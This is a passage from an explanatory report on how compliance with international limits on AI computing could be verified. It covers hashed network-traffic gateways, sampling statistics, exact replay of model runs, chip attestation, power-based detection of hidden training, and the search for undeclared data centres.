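| Limits on data links between groups of chips | High | Under 1 year |
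| Seals and packaging that show tampering with a chip | High | 1–5 years |
| Repeating samples of the declared work | Medium | 1–5 years |
| A secure processor that monitors each AI chip | Medium | 2–5 years |

The methods available soonest require inspectors on site. It would take years of research to develop the ones that would best protect secrets. Scher and Thiergart conclude that giving inspectors more access can often make up for missing technology, if governments allow it.

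To make the problem hard, Harack and colleagues assumed that developers can spread training over many small sites, that algorithms improve quickly, and that the rules cover even military and intelligence uses of AI. Their estimate of five years for verifying rules on data-centre computing rests on those assumptions. Much of the work would go into a neutral data centre that the two sides would build and guard together, with neither able to see the other's data.

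Harack and colleagues think that monitoring devices outside the AI chips could take as little as several months of focused effort to design, build and install. New security features inside the chips would take several years to reach a meaningful share of the world's stock. The external devices do not need the most advanced manufacturing, so rivals could test them or even make them together. The estimate of several months is for the devices, though, and Harack and colleagues acknowledge many open questions about the cost and difficulty of using them on a large scale.

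Baker and colleagues interviewed 18 experts and arrived at six layers of verification. Each is meant to work largely independently, so that a cheat who got past one would still face the others.

| Layer | Source of evidence | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Signed records of what each chip ran | Existing chips may be insecure and expensive to replace |
| Network taps | Data passing between machines | The most complete version needs redesigned hardware beside the chips |
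| Physical sensors | Power use and similar measurements, combined with repeated work | Imprecise, with unsolved problems of analysis |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff who choose to report | Depends on how many people know and how loyal they are |
| Staff interviews | Staff who reveal something unintentionally | Some people lie well |
| National intelligence | Human sources, intercepted communications, hacking | Other states cannot easily check the findings |

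Baker and colleagues found a plausible answer to every technical problem they identified, but they expect that a determined state could get around the first three layers until research makes substantial progress. The last three could start with little preparation.

All these timetables are judgements about equipment that mostly did not exist, and they assume serious effort. Baker and colleagues reported in early 2025 that most of the specific problems they listed were receiving little or no work. One grant round in 2024 gave $4.1 million to research on secure monitoring processors, less than the price of 140 H100 chips at about $30,000 each. Years without much more funding than that hardly count towards a five-year estimate.

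### One customer's question, from cable to verdict

In June 2026, MIRI published Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a detailed design for a full verification system. Cankaya presents it as a working draft and asks experts to find its mistakes. The design assumes that the operator and its government are working together to cheat, and that the verifier is trying to steal the operator's secrets. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) describes the main piece of equipment, a gateway on the cables that connect a data centre to the outside world.

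The system relies on hashes. A hash is a short string that a standard formula calculates from a piece of data, rather like a fingerprint. Anyone who has the data can calculate the hash, but nobody can work backwards from it, and changing one character of the data produces a completely different hash. An operator who hands over a hash today can therefore prove later which data it had, without revealing the data now. (Someone could guess very short messages and test the guesses, so each hash has to cover a larger batch of traffic.)

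Suppose a customer asks a chatbot a question. The check would work like this:

1. The question enters the data centre, and the answer leaves it, through a network tap, a device that copies passing traffic.
2. The tap calculates a hash for each batch of traffic. Only the hashes leave the building, and both sides store them.
3. The operator keeps the traffic itself and writes a manifest, which declares what work each batch belonged to.
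4. Later, the verifier picks some hashes at random and sends the list over a one-way link into a sealed room at the data centre.
5. The operator supplies the traffic behind those hashes, along with the technical details needed to repeat the work.
6. Computers belonging to each side recalculate the hashes, run the model again on the customer's question and compare the new answer with the recorded one.
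7. The computers check the work against the rules. They might check whether it was training or inference, whether the model was on an approved list, and whether the use was a forbidden one.
8. If the computers agree, the room releases a short verdict to both sides. The customer's question, the answer and the model stay inside.

The operator cannot change its account after the second step, because the verifier already has the hashes. The operator also does not know which hashes the verifier will pick.

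A single batch can contain traffic for more than one customer. Cankaya and colleagues give the example of a tap that makes one hash from every 150 packets. If one answer takes 120 packets and the next takes 70, the first hash covers all of the first answer and 30 packets of the second. The operator has to record which answers each hash covers, because it needs both questions to reproduce the first hash.

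If the operator cannot produce the data for a hash, it fails the check outright. If the repeated work gives a different answer, the two sides have to investigate, because the operator may have lied or the equipment may have malfunctioned. They also investigate if the computers in the room disagree, which leaves the check without a verdict. A dishonest computer could fail on purpose and use the missing verdict as a signal, so the two sides would agree in advance on how many failures they will tolerate.

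Because the operator keeps the records, the verifier can also examine old work later with better software. An operator that cheats would therefore have to fool both today's checks and those available in a few years.

### Avoiding chips that both sides must trust

Each side has good reason to distrust the other's chips, because a manufacturer can hide a flaw that would probably go undetected even under an electron microscope. Cankaya reports that nuclear researchers spent three decades trying to build electronics that rival states could both trust, and succeeded only with extremely simple circuits. The design therefore lets each side use its own chips and gives the other side a way to check those chips' output.

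The verifier supplies the tap, and the operator distrusts it because it might send out customer data along with the hashes. Its output therefore passes through an optical splitter, a piece of fused glass fibre that sends the same light down two paths. One path leads to the operator, who knows what the hashes should be and would notice anything extra.

The tap could still hide a message in the timing or colour of the light. To prevent this, a device belonging to the operator receives the signal and sends it on as fresh light, with its own timing. Because the operator's device could alter the hashes, another splitter sends a copy of the new signal back to the verifier's equipment, which compares it with the original.

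Both sides have to trust only the splitters, the one-way links and the enclosures. These parts do no computing, so inspectors can examine them under a microscope or take random ones to a laboratory.

The sealed room would contain at least three separate sets of computers, supplied by the operator, the verifier and a third party. They would come from different supply chains and share as little software as possible, so that one hidden flaw would be unlikely to affect all of them. The powerful AI chips that repeat the work can be ordinary, untrusted ones, because a simpler, secure computer gives them the inputs but not the operator's declared answer, which a sabotaged chip would need to fake a match.

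An operator could hide messages in the fields of a network packet that the sender can fill in freely. The gateway overwrites these fields with random numbers, but a side that chose these numbers alone could hide messages in them. Each side therefore picks a number and commits to it before seeing the other's, and the gateway combines the two. The result is random as long as at least one side chose its number at random.

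The system requires less trust in chips but a great deal of physical security. Guards and sensors must ensure that data can leave only through the tapped cables. They would watch who enters, check for radio signals and sound, and inspect the wiring. The sealed room needs even stricter protection because the verifier's computers handle the operator's secrets there. It could be as small as three racks of equipment, which would make it easier to guard than a whole data centre.

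### How many checks are enough

If a fraction p of the records are false, one random check misses them with probability 1 − p. The chance that k checks all miss is (1 − p)^k, so the chance of finding at least one false record is

1 − (1 − p)^k

If one record in 1,000 is false and the verifier makes 3,200 checks, the chance of detecting at least one false record is about 96 per cent (1 − 0.999^3,200).

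| Random checks | Chance of detection if 1% of records are false | If 0.1% are false |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 10% |
| 300 | 95% | 26% |
| 1,000 | more than 99.9% | 63% |
| 3,000 | more than 99.9% | 95% |

Because the formula does not include the total number of records, a site that handles billions of requests a day needs no more checks than one that handles millions, provided the verifier is looking for the same fraction of false records. This is the main reason to think such a system could be affordable.

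A small fraction of a very large site can still be a lot of computing. Over a year, 0.1 per cent of the work of 100,000 H100s comes to 36,500 chip-days, enough for three training runs at the level the MIRI draft would ban. If the number of false records is proportional to the computing they hide, detecting a single such run with 95 per cent confidence would take about 9,500 checks. This is practical, but the verifier must base the number of checks on the smallest violation that matters.

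The formula also assumes that a check always detects a false record. If checks did so only half the time, 3,200 of them would have about an 80 per cent chance of finding 0.1 per cent misreporting, instead of 96 per cent. Random sampling can only test work that left a record, so it misses hidden work that sends nothing through the tapped cables.

Technical faults can also make honest records fail checks. If one honest record in 10,000 failed this way, a verifier who made 3,200 checks a day would get a false alarm about every three days. Treating each alarm as cheating would soon destroy the agreement, while dismissing them all would let a real cheat blame violations on faults. Cankaya therefore wants the two sides to measure normal failure rates beforehand and agree on how to investigate failures. The draft leaves others to design that procedure, although the dispute over Iraq's weapons shows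 how badly governments can misread ambiguous evidence.

### Getting the same answer twice

Running the same model on the same question does not always give exactly the same result. Computers round numbers as they calculate, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. Suppose a computer keeps only three significant digits. If it adds 4 to 1,000, it rounds 1,004 to 1,000, and adding another 4 again gives 1,000. If it first adds the two 4s and then adds the 8 to 1,000, it rounds 1,008 to 1,010. An AI model performs billions of such additions, and their order depends on the type of chip, the software, the way operators divide work among chips and the number of requests they process together.

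A verifier who accepts small differences gives the operator room to hide information in them. Each answer can hide only a tiny amount, but a large site produces an enormous number of answers. Cankaya and colleagues consider this by far the largest remaining gap in their gateway.

The obvious remedy is to make the operator record everything that affects the rounding. Only the number of requests in each group changes during inference, and that is a single number to store. Cankaya has shown that software can reproduce the exact rounding for one small open model. The Chinese developer DeepSeek has released software designed to give identical results in a large commercial model, apparently with little loss of speed. Exact replay therefore looks more like an engineering problem than a scientific one, though no one has yet found an efficient way to emulate one chip's arithmetic on another.

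A perfect replay would show what ran, but a verifier would still have to decide whether it was allowed. Checking a model against an approved list is simple, but deciding whether a conversation helped someone plan a cyberattack takes judgement. Human inspectors cannot read the conversations without learning secrets, so Cankaya suggests placing AI inspectors in the sealed room and letting them return only a few fixed answers. An operator might learn to deceive these inspectors, and how well they could resist is an open research question.

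### Costs and missing pieces

Cankaya wants the retrofit to cost less than 10 per cent as much as the hardware it monitors, ideally less than 1 per cent, and to take weeks or months. These are design requirements, not estimates of what the retrofit will achieve.

The estimate for storage is firmer. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that the operator of a site with 100,000 chips of the H100's generation would have to keep at most about 1,260 petabytes of outgoing traffic a year. The hard drives would cost around €22.5 million, adding less than 1 per cent to the cost of the chips, which would be about $3 billion at $30,000 each. Running the drives would cost extra. The calculation assumes very wasteful storage, and sensible compression could reduce the volume of data many times over.

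A small team of engineers could build a demonstration gateway in a few months. Many of the parts already exist. The German stock exchange, for instance, uses 60 specialised devices to copy and time-stamp its network traffic. But in mid-2026 the gateway itself was still a design, and specialists had not yet tried to break a complete system.

The design is furthest along for inference, which leaves a serious gap for a cap on training compute. During training, chips exchange huge amounts of data inside the building, and little of it crosses the outside cables. A tap on those cables makes it hard to get the results of secret work out, but it does not directly show that the work is taking place. To monitor training, engineers would have to put a guarded perimeter around the whole cluster or install much faster taps inside it. They do not yet know whether the optical equipment for internal taps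 would work reliably at those speeds.

Zero-knowledge proofs might eventually replace the sealed room. Such a proof shows that a calculation gave a particular result without revealing its private inputs. One published system takes about 803 seconds on a single chip to prove one pass through a model with 13 billion weights. Cankaya calculates that 100 chips could produce around 11,000 proofs a day at that speed. If all of them passed, the verifier could be 95 per cent confident that less than 0.028 per cent of the day's requests broke the rules, even at a site with 200,000 chips.

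Proofs for a model 100 times larger would require about ten times the resources, if the trend measured so far continues. Rounding is again the harder problem, because these proofs work with whole numbers and nobody has found a practical way to reproduce an AI chip's exact rounding in them.

### Checks built into the chips

A chip could also keep its own record through attestation, in which its security features sign a certificate stating which code and data it used. This gives the most direct view of a computation, and some leading AI chips already have a version of it, called confidential computing. Harack and colleagues consider this one of two promising approaches because states could start with existing features. The other relies on network equipment like Cankaya's.

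Baker and colleagues are more doubtful about the chips' security. Individual researchers with small budgets have broken leading companies' protections. Manufacturers often cannot fix hardware flaws after production, and replacing 4 million H100s would cost about $120 billion. Rivalry between states also makes the chips harder to trust. If American-designed chips in a Chinese data centre certified what China was doing, Beijing would have to believe that the security features did nothing else, and Washington would likewise have to trust certificates from chips designed by Huawei.

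Existing features could still be useful as an additional check, because a cheat would have to defeat both the chip's certificate and the network tap. Engineers could also introduce the certificates while still developing the taps. Cankaya goes further than Baker and colleagues and recommends that researchers give very low priority to building advanced chips that two rival states could both trust.

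Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or FlexHEGs, would put a small secure processor beside the AI chip and enclose both in a case that destroys the chip if someone tampers with the case. The processor could record what is in the chip's memory, control which other chips it communicates with, or stop it from working without a valid licence. Scher and Thiergart estimated that one version would take less than two years to design and test. They estimated that a simpler version, which reports a chip's location, would take one to two years to develop and another year to produce and fit. Building the same functions into AI chips would take perhaps three to five years.

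If the cases were tamper-proof, they would keep working even in a data centre that inspectors had never found, which no network tap can do. But whoever can refuse to renew a licence can shut down another country's AI, perhaps in the middle of a war. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any such step. That would reduce the danger of abuse, but a government that depended on AI for its defence might still refuse to give foreigners any say in shutting it down.

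### Slower links between chips

States that wanted an agreement within a year would need something simpler. Scher and Thiergart favour dividing a data centre into groups of perhaps 128 chips and limiting the speed of the data links between groups. Chips within a group could still exchange data quickly, which is enough to run most text models. The slow links would prevent large training runs, which need many groups to keep exchanging updates.

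If each of the 128 chips produces 2,000 tokens (pieces of words) a second, at four bytes per token, the group sends out about 1 megabyte of text a second. A link limited to 10 megabytes a second would carry this easily. But in the simplest form of training, a model with 100 billion weights might have to exchange 200 gigabytes after every step. Each exchange would take more than five hours over the same link, and a training run can need many thousands of them.

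Inspectors could check the links with cameras and visits, without seeing any code or data. The limit would also block some legitimate work, such as producing video, which needs faster links than text. More seriously, researchers are developing training methods that exchange much less data, so a limit that works today could become too loose. The inspectorate would need the power to tighten it.

Inspectors could also read the code that the chips run, which needs no new technology but does not protect the operator's secrets. The MIRI draft would require operators to switch off chips whose use inspectors cannot check, and inspectors could confirm the shutdown from the data centre's power supply.

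### What the staff know

A large AI project involves many people who might report a violation. Baker and colleagues counted the contributors that developers had named for several models and found 287 for OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 for Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 for Google's Gemini. These lists probably leave out others who would know about a violation, such as the people who build and maintain data centres.

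In a formal whistleblower programme, employees could see some of what their employer had declared and meet the verifier regularly in person. They could report anonymously and might receive a reward. The verifier could also interview staff who did not intend to report anything and look for contradictions between their accounts. To protect other secrets, the two sides would agree beforehand on a narrow range of questions.

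The sampling formula shows roughly how much the number of people matters. If 300 people knew about a violation and each independently had a 1 per cent chance of revealing it, the chance that at least one would do so would be about 95 per cent. With 20 people, it would be about 18 per cent. The chances are not actually independent, because a government that frightens one employee into silence probably frightens the others too. A state planning to cheat would also choose a small, loyal group and watch it closely.

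Staff can also reveal tampering with the equipment. Altering a chip's design, for example, normally requires several approvals at the manufacturer and leaves a paper trail, so a government trying to sabotage the technical checks would have to involve more people. But Baker and colleagues expect this protection to weaken as AI systems do more of the work of building AI, because a secret project would then need fewer human accomplices.

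## Laboratory tests of verification methods

Researchers have tested two of these methods on real hardware. They have measured a chip's electricity use to work out what the chip is doing, and repeated declared computations to see whether the results match. Most of the tests date from 2026, and most of the electricity measurements used a single chip.

Electricity use is a side channel, a physical trace of computation measurable from outside the chip. Training and inference leave different traces because only training changes the weights. Each weight update mostly moves data in and out of memory, so the chip briefly draws less current, in a recognisable pattern.

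### Telling training from other work

In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current probe around the power cable of one Nvidia H200, a data-centre chip, and made 930 five-second recordings. They recorded inference and three kinds of training on 17 openly available language models with 4 to 21 billion weights, as well as 25 other workloads, including an idle chip. They fitted a statistical classifier to recordings of some models and tested it on the others. It sorted the recordings into training, inference and non-AI work with 97 per cent accuracy. Cutting the number of measurements per second by a factor of 256 made little difference, so a verifier would not need an especially fast sensor.

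Gargiulo and Kulp then made 680 more recordings in which they disguised training as inference in four ways. For the disguise that was hardest to detect, the original classifier caught only 30 to 74 per cent of the training, depending on the model. They then refitted the classifier with examples of three disguises and tested it on the fourth, repeating this for each disguise. It caught at least 99 per cent of the training under three of the disguises, but only 48 to 88 per cent under the hardest. An extra rule that looked for the weight update raised this to at least 98 per cent. However, they designed the rule for this disguise, so its success is little evidence that it would work against new ones. All four disguises slowed training, by 28 to 69 per cent.

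In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) tried to detect training from nine built-in readings that Nvidia chips can supply once a second, such as power, temperature and memory use. They made 1,404 runs on nine types of chip, some with eight chips working together and some with models of up to 70 billion weights. Their classifier distinguished training from everything else with 98.2 per cent accuracy. When they fitted it to eight types of chip and tested it on ordinary work on the ninth, it was right more than 99 per cent of the time.

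This study also tested adaptive evasion. In each of five rounds, Rahman and Tajdari devised new disguises against the current classifier and then refitted it. In the last round, the evader could examine how the classifier worked, and the best disguise got past it 94 per cent of the time. After refitting on other disguises of this kind, the classifier caught 43 to 87 per cent of the training hidden by disguises it had not seen. In the earlier deterrence example, with a gain of 100 and a loss of 40, detection had to exceed 71 per cent, so only the upper part of this range would deter cheating.

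Rahman and Tajdari's classifier also misclassified 3 per cent of other work as training. If that rate applied to every 30-second reading, a single chip doing only permitted work would cause nearly 90 false alarms a day.

A more basic weakness of the built-in readings is that they pass through software the operator controls. Rahman and Tajdari acknowledge that an operator could report false values unless the chip had tamper-resistant monitoring hardware. The outside probe avoids this problem, but someone has to install it beside the chip and guard it.

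### A detector that knows only permitted work

A classifier fitted to examples of cheating may miss a kind it has not seen. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tested a signature check, which needs no examples of training runs. The verifier records the supply current of the operator's chips while they do the work they are supposed to do. Afterwards, a detector raises an alarm whenever the current no longer resembles those recordings.

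Kimpson recorded 23.4 hours of current from one H200 running a small language model with 168 million weights. The permitted work was reading users' prompts, generating answers and idling. For one test day, Kimpson hid short episodes of training, lasting from five seconds to four minutes, inside the permitted inference. The detector caught all 188 of the episodes that counted, with a median delay of 3.0 seconds. (In 47 cases an alarm was already on when the episode began, and Kimpson counted these as detected.)

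The detector raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work, but the chip was running inference for only 28.5 minutes of that time and was idle for the rest. The detector raised no false alarms during inference, but the test was so short that the true rate during inference could be as high as 6.3 an hour. Even one alarm per 8.8 hours on each chip would produce about 1,100 alarms an hour at a site with 10,000 chips, too many for inspectors to investigate separately.

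The detector uses two sets of reference recordings. One trains it to recognize permitted work, and the other sets the threshold, which is how unusual a reading must be to raise an alarm. Kimpson found that mistakes in these recordings caused two very different kinds of failure.

- In a loud failure, both sets left out idling. The detector was then in alarm for 99.97 per cent of the time the chip was idle, so the verifier would know at once that something was wrong.
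- In a silent failure, idling was missing from the first set but present in the second. The threshold rose until idling no longer raised an alarm, and hidden training no longer raised one either. The detector missed all 188 episodes and stayed quiet during permitted work, just as a working one would.

This silent failure happened without any cheating, but an operator could also cause one deliberately by corrupting the recordings. Including a small amount of prohibited work in the recordings was enough to hide some training later.

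A verifier can check for silent failures by running some known training and seeing whether the detector flags it. The detector that had missed every episode flagged only 0.17 per cent of this known training, so the test would have exposed it. In one of the corrupted cases, however, the detector still flagged more than 99 per cent of openly run training while completely missing a disguised form. The test therefore has to use training that resembles what a cheater would run.

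Kimpson recommends that inspectors control the session in which the reference is recorded and spread it over several days, because a reference recorded on one day wrongly flagged 29 per cent of answer-generation on other days. Kimpson compares the problem to checking a nuclear warhead against a template, where inspectors must first be sure that the template is genuine.

An alarm shows only that the chip did something undeclared. Kimpson's detector raised an alarm almost continuously during undeclared non-AI work, which may be harmless. An agreement could address this by requiring operators to declare all their work. But a commercial data centre runs many models under changing demand, and Kimpson did not test how much recording that would take.

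Kimpson also used recordings from the same type of chip to test two classifiers that Gargiulo and Kulp had published. The one fitted to examples of disguised training caught all three hidden runs, but it also labelled every recording of prompt-reading as training. The version fitted without those examples rarely made that mistake, but it missed one of the hidden runs completely. A classifier's 97 per cent accuracy on one collection of recordings is therefore a poor guide to its accuracy on another, even when the chip is the same type.

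### How much work a power meter can miss

A verifier may need to know how much computation took place as well as what kind it was. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) tested power metering as a way to determine the amount. Every operation uses energy, so the total energy used should limit the number of operations. But on Nvidia A100 chips, the energy per operation varied by a factor of about 25, depending on the number format and the data.

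Their measure, β (beta), is the largest amount of hidden work that a power reading cannot rule out. It is a share of the declared capacity, which is what the machine could do in the same period at full speed in the declared number format. β is the smaller of two limits:

[h(c₁ − c₀) + i] / c₂  and  (1 − h)g

Here h is the share of capacity that the declared work uses. The verifier knows only that each declared operation used between c₀ and c₁ of energy. The term i is the uncertainty about the chip's background power, c₂ is the least energy a hidden operation could use, and g is how much faster hidden work could run than declared work. The left-hand limit comes from energy. The right-hand limit comes from time, because hidden work has to fit into the time the declared work leaves free.

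Suppose the verifier trusts the meter and has confirmed that the declared work ran in its declared number format. The measured values, in trillionths of a joule per operation, are then c₁ = 2.19, c₀ = 1.10, i = 0.132 and c₂ = 0.51, while g is 2. The worst case occurs when declared work uses 42 per cent of capacity. The energy limit on β is then (0.42 × 1.09 + 0.132)/0.51, or about 1.16, and the time limit is 0.58 × 2, also 1.16. β can be greater than 1 because chips run some number formats faster than the declared one.

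That figure assumes that every uncertainty favours the cheat at once, which may be impossible in practice. Kimpson and colleagues therefore ran pairs of jobs that used the same total energy, one honest and one with hidden work added. The hidden work reached 0.41 of capacity, so the true worst case lies between 0.41 and 1.16.

The table shows what these values would mean for a site with 10,000 chips, if the single-chip results applied unchanged. The last column uses the speed assumed earlier for an H100, about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and the level at which the MIRI draft would ban a training run.

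| What the verifier has | β | Hidden work, in chips running at full speed | Time to perform 10²⁴ operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| A trusted meter and a confirmed number format, worst case | 1.16 | 11,600 | 1 day |
| The same, amount hidden in the demonstration | 0.41 | 4,100 | 2.8 days |
| Also a re-run of the declared work, with the chip's clock speed known | 0.34 | 3,400 | 3.4 days |
| All the added restrictions | 0.059 | 590 | 20 days |

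Real training would take longer than these times, because some of the hidden operations were in formats that do not suit training. If hidden work has to use a format suitable for training a leading model, the worst case falls from 1.16 to 0.66, which is still 6,600 chips.

To reach the lowest value of β, 0.059, the verifier must re-run the declared work and know the clock speed at which the operator's chips ran it. The two sides' chips must use nearly the same energy for the same work. The hidden work must resemble one of two pieces of a language model that Kimpson and colleagues measured, and the chips must already be warm and loaded. Verifiers do not yet have a reliable way to observe the clock speed. Without knowing that speed, re-running the work leaves β at about 1, hardly better than the meter alone. An antenna beside the rack might eventually measure it.

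These measurements also came from the chip's own energy counter. An outside meter would pick up cooling and power-conversion equipment too, which would add uncertainty and raise β. But β falls to zero when declared work fully occupies the machine, because no time is left for anything else. This supports accounting for every chip-hour, provided the verifier can confirm that the declared work ran.

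### Kind and amount

A detector can recognise nearly all training in a test even though a power meter might miss thousands of chips' worth of work. The detectors rely mostly on the pattern of the current over a few seconds, not its overall level, while β depends only on total energy. The pattern can therefore reveal that training is running without showing how much.

Gargiulo and Kulp tested four particular disguises, whereas β accounts for any cheating that the measured energy limits permit. Kimpson and colleagues did not report whether a pattern detector would have detected the hidden work in their matched pairs of jobs. It might have, in which case using both methods would be stronger than using either alone.

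The rule being verified determines which result matters more. If a site may only run inference, the verifier only needs to recognise training. A cap like the one in the MIRI draft is harder to check because it permits training below a certain size, so the verifier also needs to know how much training took place. The pattern detectors do not measure this, and a power meter measures it poorly.

### From one chip to a data centre

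A meter on each chip would be expensive and intrusive, so a verifier would probably prefer one for a rack or a whole building. Large training runs should be visible at that level. Thousands of chips calculate together and then pause to exchange results, about once a second, so the site's power use rises and falls regularly. Rahman and Tajdari also cite measurements across Microsoft's data centres that showed systematic differences in power use between training and inference.

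Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, built a detector that follows this rhythm even when it speeds up or slows down. In tests on simulated power readings, when the operator did not try to hide, the detector found training in at least 96 per cent of five-minute periods, with false alarms in 1 per cent. The meter would need to take only two readings a second.

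A 1 per cent false-alarm rate for each five-minute period would mean about three false alarms a day at an honest site, so the researchers also tested the combined evidence from 24 hours. They set this test to raise a false alarm on about one day in a thousand at an honest site. Of the eight kinds of disguise they tried, only one hid much training. Its strongest form concealed up to 73 per cent of the five-minute periods, but the day-long test still caught 87 per cent of those runs. Watching for longer would not have caught most of the runs it missed, because their readings were too similar to those of an honest site.

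In a small experiment on a real A100, a model with 30 million weights also needed 93 per cent more computing to reach the same quality when its training was disguised. No one knows whether this holds for larger models. If it does, a hidden run would need nearly twice as many chips or nearly twice as much time, which would give other methods a better chance of finding it.

The simulation is weaker evidence than the laboratory recordings. Its model of training power rests on published measurements, but Kimpson and colleagues had to invent the model of inference power and could not check it against a real site. The detector responds to any regular rhythm, so it would also respond to some harmless work and to training that an agreement allowed. Real sites may smooth their power use to protect the electricity grid. This would weaken the signal, and inspectors would then need a meter closer to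 the chips. The team plans to test an outside meter on many real chips but does not yet have the equipment.

Of these tests, Rahman and Tajdari's work on groups of eight chips came closest to large-scale hardware. Their classifier detected at least 99.6 per cent of disguised training, a higher rate than on single chips, because communication between chips gave it more information. The result is encouraging, but the classifier relied on the chips' own readings, and the test used far fewer than 10,000 chips.

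### Repeating the declared work

Tests of this method have gone further for inference than for training. *DiFR* (2025) replayed a model's answers to check whether the provider had secretly substituted a compressed version, which is cheaper to run. About 300 tokens of output were enough to distinguish the compressed version from the original almost perfectly. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) repeats the generation with the same random seed and counts the tokens that differ. Both methods tolerate small differences between the original output and the repeated one.

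Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, tried to eliminate the differences. Repeated runs of models from several developers gave results identical to the last bit, as long as everything that affects rounding stayed the same. Chips of the same type rented from two companies also produced identical results. The exceptions came from a few routines that add numbers in an unpredictable order, and other software can avoid these routines.

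Cankaya's program imitates the rounding of Nvidia chips on ordinary processors. It reproduced parts of a model with 4 billion weights as they would run on four types of Nvidia chip. In the most complicated part, it matched all 71 million intermediate values. A verifier could therefore check some work without owning the same chips or trusting them. Imitation is slow, but Cankaya estimates that tens to hundreds of processors would be enough, because the verifier needs only a sample. The program does not yet cover the mixture-of-experts design that most leading models use, and Cankaya did not test training.

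Training is harder to repeat. Two honest runs of the same procedure from different random starting points end with different weights, so a verifier has no single correct result to compare with. *SciCheck* (2026) notes that short stretches of training from a saved copy, like those in Shavit's proposal, are repeatable apart from rounding. *OVIG* (2026) describes exact replay as difficult to deploy in training systems optimised for speed.

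The company Gensyn has shown that the steps of a modest-sized training run can be reproduced exactly. *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) describes a model with 1.6 billion weights, trained on 48 H100s for about four weeks. The team fixed the order of every addition, the order of the data and the way the chips combined their results, so anyone can repeat any of the roughly 81,000 steps on a single ordinary computer with an Nvidia, Intel-type or Apple chip and get exactly the same result.

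The method made training about five times as expensive as with standard software. That would be a heavy burden on a run costing hundreds of millions of dollars. But part of the expense comes from making very different chips produce the same results, which would be unnecessary if the verifier used the same type of chip as the operator.

The run used about 4 × 10²¹ FLOP, by the usual estimate of six operations per weight for each token of training text. That is below the MIRI draft's reporting threshold and about 1/260 of the level at which it would ban a run. Donaghy and colleagues also published all their data and copies of the model saved at regular intervals, so they had no secrets to protect. A government might consider the same information about its own training run to be among its most sensitive, and Scher and Thiergart compare it to the location of nuclear weapons. An inspector would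 have to repeat the steps of that run inside a sealed room like the one in Cankaya's design, and no one has yet tested exact replay of training under those conditions.

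## Evidence on whether hidden chips and data centres could be found

Power meters, network taps and replays of declared work can only check data centres that inspectors know about. A state could avoid them by training its model on hidden chips. Some evidence on whether such chips would stay hidden comes from analysts who have spent several years counting AI chips and finding data centres from public information. Further evidence comes from the United States' attempt, since October 2022, to keep its best chips out of China.

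### How large a secret project would be

Suppose an agreement bans training runs above 10²⁶ operations. The largest run known by mid-2026 was five times that size. It produced the model Grok 4, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the AI industry. If each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, about a fifth of an H100's peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic, a run at the limit needs

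10²⁶ / (4 × 10¹⁴) = 2.5 × 10¹¹ chip-seconds

or about 2.9 million chip-days. Some 32,000 H100s could finish it in 90 days. (The MIRI draft assumes that each chip does 2.5 times as much useful work, which would reduce the number to about 13,000.)

The number of chips the project would need depends on who made them. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to sell 5.9 million chips in 2026, with the combined computing power of 23 million H100s. The project would need about 8,200 Nvidia chips of that average power, or about 55,000 Huawei chips. Judging by the power use of large sites now operating, it would draw roughly 50 to 70 megawatts.

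### Counting chips at the factory

Inspectors would have few factories to watch. The main ones belong to TSMC and to the three companies that make most of the high-bandwidth memory in AI chips, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron. By late 2025 the five largest designers of AI chips had shipped about 20 million of them, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*.

A few companies also own most of the chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) attributes over 70 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025 to Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle. Google alone had about a quarter, equal to 5 million H100s, which implies a world total of around 20 million. Chinese companies owned just over 5 per cent, not counting smuggled chips. Customs and production data in Epoch AI's *AI chips* suggest that since 2022 about 72 per cent of AI compute has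 ended up in the United States and 10 per cent in China. An agreement between those two countries would therefore cover about four-fifths of that compute.

These totals come from sales figures and company accounts, and they are too rough to reveal a missing cluster. In April 2026 Epoch AI found that it had counted some of Oracle's chips twice. According to its *Changelog*, the mistake had added about a million H100-equivalents, or 5 per cent of the total. The error was about thirty times the size of the secret project. Inspectors with factory records and serial numbers could count new chips much more accurately, but they would also have to trace the millions already sold.

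Rapid growth in sales only partly reduces the problem of chips sold before a register began. The computing power sold each quarter has been growing about 2.5-fold a year. If that continued, these older chips would provide only about 16 per cent of total computing power two years after the register began. But they would still exist, and whether there were enough of them for a secret project would depend on their number rather than their share of the world's stock.

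China's own production is harder to count from outside. Epoch AI added up the memory Huawei could obtain and expects the company to make about 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, equal to 880,000 H100s. The Wall Street Journal separately reported that Huawei expected to ship the same number of chips. The 55,000 needed for the secret project would be about two weeks' output. But half of Huawei's chips probably use a more common kind of memory, so counting scarce high-bandwidth memory would miss them, and a treaty would need inspectors inside Chinese factories.

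Chipmaking may also become less concentrated. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, cites an estimate that meters built into chips would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread. Ansari warns that production could spread to more manufacturers over a similar period.

### Finding data centres from above

Large AI data centres are easy to distinguish from warehouses in satellite images. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes three features to look for: cooling units with large fans, rows of backup generators, and an electrical substation. Analysts count and measure the fans to estimate how much heat the site can remove, and from that its power and number of chips. Epoch AI expects about 80 per cent of its power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. In the United States, analysts can also read the local air pollution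 permits that diesel generators require.

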